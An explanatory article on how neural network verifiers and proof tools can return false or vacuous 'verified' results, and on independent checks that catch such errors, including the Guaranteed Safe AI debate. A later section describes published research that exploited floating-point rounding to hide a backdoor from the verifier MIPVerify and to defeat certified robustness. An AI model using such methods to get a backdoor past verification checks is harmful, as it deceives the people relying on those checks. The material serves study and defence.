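# Errors in theorem provers and verifiers used on AI systems, and independent ways to catch them

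## What a verifier's answer means and how it can be wrong

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input it could receive. Engineers have long used it on computer chips and conventional software. Since around 2010, researchers have also applied it to neural networks, which can pass many tests and still fail on an input that lies between two tested ones. The programs that produce these proofs have bugs, some of which cause them to accept a false statement without reporting an error. Anyone relying on a "verified" result therefore needs to know how the program reached it and which parts of that work someone else can repeat.

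### The programs and a standing example

A *verifier* takes a system, such as a trained neural network, together with a property and a range of allowed inputs, and tries to decide whether the property holds on the whole range. Many verifiers rely on an *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories), a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints over numbers and other data can all hold at once. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built *Reluplex*, an SMT solver specifically for neural networks, because general-purpose solvers could not handle them. On eight simple queries about aircraft-control networks, with a four-hour limit, the solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none and two others answered two each. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

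A *theorem prover* searches for a proof of a statement in a formal logic, which can express much more than constraints on numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists one theorem prover, Imandra, among the tools researchers have used to verify neural networks. With a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person or an AI model writes the proof, and a small component of the assistant, called the kernel, does the final check. Researchers have used Rocq to prove how well a trained network will generalise to new data.

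The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers between its inputs and outputs. Each of these neurons applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

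Developers had tested earlier versions of the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that no number of simulations is enough for a network, because its inputs vary continuously, so they set out to prove ten properties instead. Some properties concern all or most of the 45 networks and others concern a single one, for a total of 171 network-property pairs. Reluplex proved the property for 130 pairs, reported a counterexample for 36 and ran out of time on five. Speed is no longer the obstacle on networks of this size. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) tabulates a run of ACAS Xu problems in which most tools answered within half a minute.

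### One formula and three verdicts

Nearly every question that people put to a neural network verifier has the same form, which Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, write as

for all x in C, h(x) > 0.

Here C is the set of allowed inputs, and h is a number computed from the network's outputs that is positive exactly when the network behaves as required. For example, ACAS Xu's property 3 requires that the network not output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. C contains every input with a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a nearly opposite heading, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. h(x) is the score of "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other four scores. The network outputs the advice with the lowest score,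 so if h(x) is positive, it outputs something other than "clear of conflict".

A verifier can return one of three verdicts. *Verified* means that the tool proved the property. *Falsified* means that it found a counterexample, which is an allowed input on which the property fails. *Inconclusive* means that it did neither, which includes timeouts and crashes.

Many tools print "UNSAT" for a verified property because the solver is asked to find an input that violates it, meaning an x in C with h(x) ≤ 0. If these constraints are unsatisfiable, no violating input exists, and the property holds. "SAT" means that the solver found a violating input. The annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, follows the same convention. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that its specifications describe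 counterexamples, so the person who writes a specification has to negate the property by hand.

| Verdict | Typical output | What it asserts | What an outsider can rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | UNSAT | h(x) > 0 for every x in C | Nothing, unless the tool also leaves a record of its reasoning |
| Falsified | SAT | h(x) ≤ 0 for one given x in C | The network, once, on that x |
| Inconclusive | unknown, timeout, error | Nothing about the property | Nothing |

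### Two ways to be wrong

A tool is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it reports as proved every true statement within its stated scope, such as linear properties of ReLU networks. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a tool that always returns "inconclusive" is sound and one that always returns "verified" is complete.

A *false proof* is a verdict of "verified" for a property that does not hold. A *missing proof* is a failure to prove a property, whether or not the property holds. VNN-COMP scores the two differently, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and none for an inconclusive one, and deducting 150 for an incorrect one.

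Verifiers commonly fail to find a proof, and the failure often reflects the limits of the tool more than a flaw in the network. On one ACAS Xu property, Reluplex ran for more than five days without reaching a verdict. In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) then proved the property in about four hours with ReluVal, a verifier that uses a different method.

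When developers call a tool sound, they usually mean that its algorithm is sound. Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex's rules are sound and complete, but they also warned that their program, which rounds numbers to run faster, is not guaranteed to be sound. Zhou and colleagues note that any implementation can have bugs even when its theory is sound. Some tools use methods that do not prove their answers even in theory. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 competition, samples many inputs and prints "unsat" when it is fairly confident that no violation exists. Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with five for NeuralSAT and two for CORA. Under a more lenient rule for accepting counterexamples, the SobolBox count rose to 437.

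The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a verdict to be trustworthy. For a Reluplex proof about ACAS Xu, it includes the written property, the translation of the network into constraints, Reluplex's code, its modified version of GLPK (an open-source package that handles the linear equations), the compiler and the processor. Current tools usually add an earlier step, converting the trained network into a standard file format called ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues describe that conversion as largely manual and unverified. An error in any of these parts can produce a false proof.

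### Why "falsified" is easier to trust than "verified"

When the verdict is "falsified", most of the trusted base no longer needs to be trusted, because the tool returns an input that anyone can run through the network to check the output. For ACAS Xu, the input is five numbers and the output is five scores. If the input lies in C and the output violates the property, it does not matter how the tool found the input or how many bugs the tool has. VNN-COMP settles disagreements in this way. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so when one tool reports a violation and another reports a proof, the tool reporting the violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run.

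A counterexample also gives engineers a specific input to investigate. Property 8 requires that, when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network either repeat that advice or output "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input on which the network did neither. The result matched a discrepancy that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

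Verifiers sometimes report false counterexamples. Reluplex reported counterexamples to property 2 for two networks that have none, an error that Wang and colleagues attribute to rounding. Such errors are usually easy to catch by running the network on the reported input.

A "verified" answer can't be checked by running the network, because it covers infinitely many inputs. Trying a million of them only repeats the kind of testing that verification was supposed to improve on. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding such properties for ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a violation always has a short proof (the input itself), but nobody knows a way to guarantee a short proof that no violation exists. "Verified" is also the more common answer. In the main track of the 2025 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems and answered "unsat", meaning no violation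 exists, on 1,493 of them.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a network with one input s, two ReLU neurons and the output

h(s) = 0.5 + ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s),

where s may lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The property is h(s) > 0, and it is true. Up to s = −0.5 both ReLU terms are zero and h equals 0.5. From there h climbs to 1 at s = 0, and then it stays at 1, because both terms grow at the same rate. The minimum is 0.5.

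A verifier computes bounds on h instead of reading its minimum off a graph. The simplest method is *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with the range it can lie in. With s in [−1, 1], the sum s + 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 1.5], so the first ReLU term lies in [0, 1.5]. The second lies in [0, 1]. The lower bound on h combines the smallest possible value of what is added with the largest possible value of what is subtracted, which gives 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. The true minimum is well above this, but a lower bound of −0.5 does not show that h is positive, so the verdict is inconclusive so far.

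The bound is correct but too loose. For h to reach −0.5, s would have to be at most −0.5, to make the first term 0, and also equal to 1, to make the second term 1. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives this as the reason such bounds are usually very loose. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with the function 2x − x on [0, 1]. Its values run from 0 to 1, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 2.

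The remedy is to split the range into pieces and bound each piece separately, because the terms can vary less over a narrow piece.

| Range of s | ReLU(s + 0.5) | ReLU(s) | Lower bound on h |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] | 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5 |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0] | 0.5 + 0 − 0 = 0.5 |
| [0, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] | [0, 1] | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
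| [0.5, 1] | [1, 1.5] | [0.5, 1] | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 |

The tool first splits the input range at 0, which gives a positive lower bound on the left half. On the right half the lower bound is exactly 0, which does not prove h > 0, so the tool splits that half again at 0.5. The lower bound is now positive on each of [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. Together these intervals cover the whole input range, so the tool reports "verified".

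This procedure is called *branch and bound*. The tool bounds the output on a region and discards the region if the bound proves the property there. Otherwise, it splits the region and repeats this on each part. It also tries individual inputs, and it stops and reports "falsified" if one violates the property. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools in the competition have converged on branch and bound.

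However, they use better bounds than the ones above. ReluVal, for instance, carries formulas through the network where it can, instead of bare ranges. On [0, 1] both neurons receive inputs that are never negative, so ReluVal can write h as 0.5 + (s + 0.5) − s. The s cancels, and the bound is exactly 1 without a second cut. Tools also differ in what they split. ReluVal halves the range of an input, while Reluplex picks a neuron and treats separately the case where its ReLU passes the value through and the case where it returns zero. In the small example, the cut at s = 0 both halves the input range and separates the second neuron's two cases, because that neuron switches on at s = 0.

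For a single ACAS Xu network, splitting on every neuron would give 2^300 cases. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds settled the rest. Even so, proving property 1 on 41 networks took 1,522,384 splits, which is too many for a person to read through.

### The same tool with one bug

Suppose the programmer makes a mistake in the line that computes the lower bound, so the code subtracts the *smallest* value of the second term instead of the *largest*. Reluplex's rule for this step uses the upper bound of every term with a negative coefficient, but the buggy code uses the lower bound.

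Now give the tool a false property on the same range:

0.2 + ReLU(s) − ReLU(s + 0.5) > 0.

The left-hand side reaches its minimum at s = 0, where it equals 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3. The property fails for every s from −0.3 to 1, or 65% of the range. A correct tool computes the bound 0.2 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.3, which is inconclusive, so it tries an input such as s = 0 and reports "falsified". The buggy tool computes 0.2 + 0 − 0 = 0.2, which is positive, so it reports "verified" without any splits.

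The tool gives this verdict without a crash or warning, which makes this a *silent bug*. The bug can also look like an improvement. On the true property from before, the buggy tool computes 0.5 + 0 − 0 = 0.5 on the whole range, which happens to be the exact minimum, and it finishes in one step where the correct tool had to split twice. A developer who tried the new version only on properties known to hold would see only correct answers, produced faster than before.

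An error in the other direction would be easier to catch. If the code added 1 to every upper bound, the lower bounds on h would come out too low, and the tool would never verify the true property, however finely it divided the range. Somebody would soon investigate because the missing proof would annoy users, who have no particular reason to notice a false proof.

In this toy case a few random inputs would reveal the error, because the property fails on most of the range. A real network has more input variables, and the property may fail only in a tiny part of C, which random inputs could miss. Zhou and colleagues found a similar bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The library assumed that two settings of a certain type of layer were always equal, and when they were not, it produced unsound results without warning. Its developers have since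 fixed this. The branching half of the procedure can also fail. If a tool loses one region out of a million, and the property fails only there, all the remaining regions will pass and the tool will wrongly report that the property holds.

Someone deciding whether to rely on "verified" can check the trusted base in order, starting where an error would make the later checks pointless. The statement comes first, since even a flawless proof is useless if h encodes the wrong requirement. The arithmetic comes next, because the proof may concern exact numbers while the deployed network rounds. The third check is whether the tool can supply a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate and simpler program can check, and the fourth is how far to trust that program. If an AI model wrote the proof, its origin also needs checking. The tool's record on problems with known answers is further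 evidence. Testing the tool on the false property above would have exposed the planted bug immediately, and a second verifier with independently written code would very probably have done the same. If the verdict is inconclusive, a separate question is whether the failure to find a proof is any evidence that the property is false.

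## Checking that the proved statement is the intended one

A verifier proves the statement in its input files, which may not be the one its user intended. For a neural network, the statement consists of the set C of allowed inputs, the required behaviour h and the network itself, and people make mistakes in all three.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The set C may be smaller than intended. ACAS Xu's property 3 covers bearings within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. If an engineer entered 0.06 degrees by mistake, the range of bearings would be 57 times too narrow, and a "verified" result would leave almost all the intended encounters unchecked.

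For image classifiers, C is hard to get right even without slips, because nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels are realistic photographs. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that specifications usually cover small regions around the training images instead. The standard property is *robustness*: if an image x differs from a given image x̂ by at most ε, then the outputs f(x) and f(x̂) differ by at most δ. Proving this around every training image still doesn't cover new photographs that differ from all of them by more than ε.

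The requirement h may have the wrong sign or label. ACAS Xu chooses the advice with the lowest score, while most classifiers choose the highest. Someone used to classifiers might encode property 3 as "the score of 'clear of conflict' is not the highest". A network that wrongly advises "clear of conflict" would pass this check, because it gives that advice the lowest score.

Negating the property by hand is another source of error. Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the correct one must score higher than the other nine. A counterexample is an image on which *at least one* of the nine scores as high as the correct label. If the author joins the nine conditions with "and" instead of "or", the solver will look for an image on which *all* nine score that high. Such images are much rarer, so the tool may well report "verified" for a network that misclassifies.

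These slips are hard to spot by reading. In VNN-LIB, the language that most verifiers accept, the one-line robustness formula becomes a couple of thousand lines for a small image network. Cordeiro and colleagues add that VNN-LIB has no formal definition of its meaning, or even of its syntax. Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let people write a short, readable definition that a program translates for the solver.

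Finally, the network being verified may differ from the one that was trained. Verifiers work on an exported copy f\*, so the proof is about f\*, not the original f. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two can differ. A common way to export a network is to run it on a sample input and record the operations. If the code contains a branch, the copy may include only the path that the sample took. The copy and the original can also differ in how they pad the edges of an image or which parts of a text they mask. In such cases the copy still loads and runs, and the verifier can still prove properties of it.

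### A vacuous proof

A proof is *vacuous* if no case satisfies its assumptions. Take the false property from the previous section, g(s) > 0, where

g(s) = 0.2 + ReLU(s) − ReLU(s + 0.5)

and s runs from −1 to 1. Now suppose that the person writing the file swaps the two limits, so that the file requires s ≥ 1 and s ≤ −1. The solver searches for a number that satisfies both limits and also g(s) ≤ 0. No number satisfies even the two limits, so the solver correctly answers "UNSAT", and the tool prints "verified".

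| Question for the solver | Correct limits | Swapped limits |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any allowed s? | SAT | UNSAT |
| Is there an allowed s with g(s) ≤ 0? | SAT (s = 0) | UNSAT |
| Is there an allowed s with g(s) > 0? | SAT (s = −1) | UNSAT |
| Is there an allowed s with g(s) ≤ 1,000? | SAT (s = 0) | UNSAT |

With the swapped limits, the tool will "prove" that g is always positive, that it is never positive and that it always exceeds 1,000, and none of these proofs depends on the network.

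Contradictory assumptions also make every statement provable in a proof assistant. If the assumptions include both P and not-P, then "P or Q" follows from P for any statement Q, and Q follows because not-P rules out the first option. In a long development, the contradictory assumptions may be in different files, written by different people who each had something sensible in mind.

### Four checks, in order

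1. **Prove that the assumptions can be met.** Give the solver the constraints on C without the property and ask for any solution. If it finds none, every proof on C is vacuous. If it finds one, look at whether it is a realistic input. Then take recorded inputs that the property is meant to cover and count how many lie in C, which would expose the mix-up of degrees and radians. Automated pipelines do not always include this step. *Containment Verification* (2026), which covers software that restricts what AI agents can do, concedes that a safety condition can pass all three of its automatic checks vacuously, and proposes a test for emptiness.

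2. **Try to prove "false" from the assumptions.** In a proof assistant, the assumptions can include claims about every possible function or program, and an example that satisfies them all may be hard to build. In that case, keep the assumptions, replace the conclusion with "false" and run the same proof search. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. If it fails, they may still do so, which is why an explicit example is better evidence wherever one is available.

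3. **Break the property and see whether the verdict changes.** The true property in the previous section was h(s) > 0, where the minimum of h is 0.5. Asking for h(s) > 0.6 should produce a counterexample, such as s = −1. Other useful changes are to reverse the inequality, swap two labels or widen C until it includes an input that is known to fail. If the tool still reports "verified", the statement does not depend on the part that changed. For ACAS Xu, one can also skip the network and make up five scores with "clear of conflict" the lowest. If the encoded property 3 accepts them, someone has confused lowest with highest.

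4. **Run known inputs through both networks.** Compare every output of the exported copy with the original, not just the winning label, and allow for small differences due to rounding. The inputs should exercise each branch in the code and include awkward cases, such as images with content at the edges. This is ordinary testing and can't prove that the networks agree everywhere. The standard format offers no way to state such a claim anyway, since a VNN-LIB file can refer to only one network at a time. But many export errors, such as a swapped axis, disturb most outputs and will show up within a few runs.

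### One definition for running and proving

TorchLean, built by George and colleagues, is designed to remove the gap between f and f\* instead of testing for it. The user writes the network inside the proof assistant Lean, in a style like that of PyTorch, the most common library for training networks. TorchLean turns the program into a graph in which each node is one basic operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, with an exact mathematical definition. The network's meaning is the function computed by evaluating the nodes in order.

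The same graph can run on different kinds of numbers. With exact real numbers, it is the function that theorems are about. With 32-bit machine numbers, it is a program that can train and make predictions. With intervals, it computes bounds like those in the previous section. For supported operations, proofs show that each node's bounds contain its true values, and these proofs combine into one for the whole graph. TorchLean can also check an outside verifier's bounds against the graph, so users don't have to trust that verifier.

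Lean's type system rules out some mistakes before a program runs. Suppose a classifier processes ten images at once and has ten labels, with one correction term per label. A program that adds the ten terms along the wrong axis applies one correction per image instead of one per label. The sizes match, so an ordinary library raises no error, and the outputs look plausible. In TorchLean, the sizes are part of each array's type, and the programmer must write out any step that stretches one array to fit another.

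This makes verification slower and limits what it can prove. In an experiment on a neural controller, one stage of the search took about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with its explicit model of 32-bit arithmetic, compared with 0.015 seconds in Python. On 30 problems with a network that reads handwritten digits, the methods inside Lean proved at most six. The outside tool α-CROWN found sufficient bounds for 13, but George and colleagues count those bounds as trusted only once Lean has replayed them.

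TorchLean still requires users to trust several components. Code for graphics processors runs outside Lean and is assumed to agree with the graph, which developers can test but have not proved. The same is true of Lean's fast built-in machine numbers, which the digit experiment used. Imported networks must also pass through a converter, which was a Python script in the digit experiment, so they still need the fourth check above.

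### What the theorems about lean-zip left out

The limits of a proof are easier to see in ordinary software. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data.

Any short file meets this theorem's one assumption, so the theorem is not vacuous. But a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover what the decompressor does with data that the compressor did not produce, which is what an attacker would send. Lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format that close some of these gaps.

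kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts an attempt to break the library by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of mutated inputs and watching for crashes. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and gave the rest to an AI agent, Claude. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs. They found no memory errors in the proved code. Lean itself deserves part of the credit, since its design prevents many memory errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem. The runs did turn up two flaws elsewhere.

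One flaw was in the Lean *runtime*, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, so the program reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read an enormous amount of data into them. A crafted 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. When the post appeared, the flaw affected every version of Lean 4 released so far, and a fix was pending.

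The other was in lean-zip's own archive reader, which takes the size of a compressed file from the archive's header without checking it against the actual file. If the header gives a size of several exabytes, the program runs out of memory and crashes. The standard unzip program handles the same file correctly. No theorem covered the archive reader, although a user who heard that lean-zip was "verified" would probably have assumed otherwise. Comparing a list of the parts that have theorems with a list of the parts that handle untrusted input would have revealed the gap without any fuzzing.

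### From ordinary language to logic

Requirements usually start as sentences, and people increasingly use language models to translate them into formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on formally verifying the plans of AI agents. It found that these translations are highly accurate in syntax but much less accurate in meaning, so a proof based on them may give false assurance.

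Software can check a formula's syntax automatically, but checking that it has the right meaning requires knowing what the author intended. For example, the rule "an administrator must approve every deletion" can be written as two different formulas. One requires that for each deletion there is some administrator who approved it. The other requires a single administrator who approved all of them. A solver will accept either, since both are well formed. A log in which two administrators split the approvals between them satisfies the first formula but violates the second.

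That example also suggests having a person judge concrete cases instead of formulas. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends using AI to search for surprising consequences of a draft specification, so that the people who wrote it can see what it allows. When an AI system wrote both the theorem and its proof, the precautions should also include checking that the theorem is the one somebody asked for.

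### Properties such as "causes no harm"

All of the properties so far can at least be written down. "This system causes no harm" is more difficult, because it concerns what happens in the world after the system produces its output. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to make such claims provable. Their design has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
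- a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a bound on the probability of failure.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models from level 0, which means no model, to level 5, where no model is necessary because the specification holds in every possible world. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. The paper grades specifications on a similar scale, from no specification, through handwritten rules for limited properties, to a complete account of everything that people might want.

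The paper acknowledges that "harm" is hard to define. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding only advice that the system "believes" is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

Errors in the world model also weaken such a guarantee. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guarantee after 1,000 steps is only about 37%. Reaching 99% would take an error rate of about one in 100,000. The value of ε has to come from observation, since no proof can supply it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) similarly argues that world models learned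 from data shift the work of checking against reality to the model itself but don't eliminate it.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that formal guarantees are out of reach in the near term for the threats that matter most. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical objects. Engineers formally verified software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. They proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, not that the rover would land. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

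Biology shows how large the remaining problem is. Dickson wrote that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects over years on a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Simulating a body would also require measurements of its starting state that nobody can make. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the same complaint about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but supported using AI to produce verified software.

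Dickson also raised a physical version of the export problem. A buyer with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser would still need to know that the machine on the bench is the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden changes. A user of a chatbot on a remote server can't inspect anything.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be useful without being exact. It only has to be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps more. Interval arithmetic does the same with numbers. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody knows the exact temperature or starting conditions. While the system runs, a monitor can compare observations with the model and switch to a cautious backup if they diverge. The post suggests cryptographic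 authentication in answer to Dickson's question about the machine on the bench, but notes that this works only if the hardware is trustworthy.

For viruses, the post proposes comparing each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether the virus could get in. This would require far less computation than simulating a body, though it would also block some useful gene therapies. It would also change the statement being proved from "this sequence cannot cause harm" to the narrower "this virus cannot enter a human cell". The narrower statement leaves out a route Dickson had already mentioned, in which someone inserts the sequence directly into a cell's DNA. It may well be worth proving, but anyone relying on the proof needs to know which statement it covers.

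Some of the dispute is about what the advocates had promised. Dickson took them to be promising a failure rate of zero. A commenter objected that they had made narrower claims, such as that a synthesiser could be provably unable to make *certain* pathogens. The response post denies any promise of "100% safety" and concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, but recommends it for well-understood areas such as electrical grids and supply chains.

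In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, whose earlier paper with Max Tegmark was one of Dickson's main targets, replied that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones with verification in mind. Another commenter agreed about a program's own behaviour but not about its effects on other systems. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests to a database server and triggers an undiscovered bug. A specification that ruled this out would have to describe every other system the program might affect. This seems to me the strongest objection in the exchange, because faster computers and better provers would not help with it. Omohundro answered that the aim was to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, which is a property of the infrastructure and therefore much easier to state.

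### Where the argument stands in 2026

The largest test of the proposal has moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that AI could run physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, which made training specialised ones for the programme less useful. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency then dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

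Dalrymple has since become an adviser to the programme and, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, now favours a different approach to AI safety, announced in April 2026. The new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme still hopes to extend its methods to energy, transport and medical devices later.

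ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, not to Dickson's arguments, so the change does not settle the dispute. But it fits one of Dickson's predictions, that AI would help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications. Ten agents were able to write lean-zip and prove theorems about it, but nobody had given them a theorem about the archive reader. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme's budget now goes to tools that help people audit both.

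## Matching the arithmetic of the proof to the deployed system

A proof about a network normally treats it as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision. The computer that runs the network keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every step. Its output can therefore differ from the output in the proof, even if the statement being proved is right and the exported network matches the trained one.

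### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers store most fractions in *floating point*, as a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two. Double precision (64 bits) keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. Single precision (32 bits), the usual default in machine learning libraries, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. When a result has more digits than the format allows, the processor rounds it, normally to the nearest number the format can store.

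Double precision can store every whole number up to 2^53 but not 2^53 + 1, which lies halfway between two storable numbers. This makes the order of additions matter. The exact sum of 2^53, 1 and −2^53 is 1, but a computer can get other answers:

| Order | Rounding down | Rounding to nearest | Rounding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Down" means towards minus infinity. In the first row, the processor rounds 2^53 + 1 before it subtracts, so the 1 becomes either 0 or 2. In the second row, the two large numbers cancel first and nothing needs rounding.

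A neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits that sum among many small units before combining their partial results. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations without requiring identical digits, attributes the variation in outputs to the order of the additions, the merging of several operations into one, and scheduling. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that the ONNX format for network files does not prescribe an order of operations. Two machines can therefore load the same file and compute different outputs, so a counterexample found on one machine may fail to replay on another.

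### Three different questions

Asking whether a verifier "handles rounding" can mean any of three things:

- *Is the verifier's own rounding safe?* A verifier also computes its bounds on a machine that rounds. If the true lower bound is slightly negative and rounding makes it positive, the result is a false proof. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, cites work by Jin and colleagues in which rounding exaggerated the distance around an input that a tool certified as safe. They found misclassified inputs inside the exaggerated part.
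- *Do the bounds hold for the ideal network*, the function on real numbers?
- *Do the bounds hold for the deployed network*, with its own number format, software libraries and order of operations?

The small network from the first section shows how the answers can differ. For s between 0 and 1, ReluVal's lower bound on h(s) = 0.5 + (s + 0.5) − s was exactly 1. Suppose a computer evaluates h from left to right in single precision at s = 3 × 2^−26, or about 0.00000004. It rounds s + 0.5 up to 0.5 + 2^−24, rounds the next sum down to 1, subtracts s and returns 1 − 2^−24, or about 0.99999994. The bound h(s) ≥ 1 therefore holds in exact arithmetic but not on the deployed network. The original property, h(s) > 0, still holds because its margin is millions of times larger than the error.

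Most verifiers aim to bound the ideal network, and many do not fully achieve even that. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) note that most complete verifiers use floating point internally without firm guarantees on its accuracy. They also argue that removing these errors would not be enough, because the deployed network rounds as well.

### How researchers exploited the gap

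Zombori and colleagues tested MIPVerify, which turns verification into a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They built a small network with a neuron that should reach ω − ω + 1 on some inputs, where ω is at least 2^54. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solvers that MIPVerify relies on rearrange sums in ways users can't easily control, and they rounded away the 1, so they missed every input belonging to one of the two classes.

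The team tried 8,500 settings of the network with each of three solvers, and every time MIPVerify wrongly reported that no violation existed. Weights as large as 2^54 would look suspicious, so the team spread ω over 20 or 50 layers of ordinary-looking weights. With all three solvers, MIPVerify missed the violation in this version in more than 92% of cases at ω = 2^54 and in every case at larger values. Such a component can act as a backdoor when attached to a network that recognises handwritten digits. It changes the network's behaviour when one corner pixel is bright but leaves the verification result unchanged. Adding a very small perturbation to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected that others would be possible.

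Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that a verifier can wrongly certify a network that nobody has tampered with. They took ordinary trained image classifiers and dimmed a test image until MIPVerify only just certified it as robust. They then used MIPVerify to find the nearby image that came closest to being misclassified, and made tiny random changes to that image until the real software misclassified it.

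This worked in 82 of 320 cases, made up of 64 images each tested with five ways of running the same network. The success rate depended heavily on the software. On a graphics processor, the search succeeded in 8 of 64 cases when the library computed convolutions by ordinary matrix multiplication, and in 32 of 64 when it used the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately.

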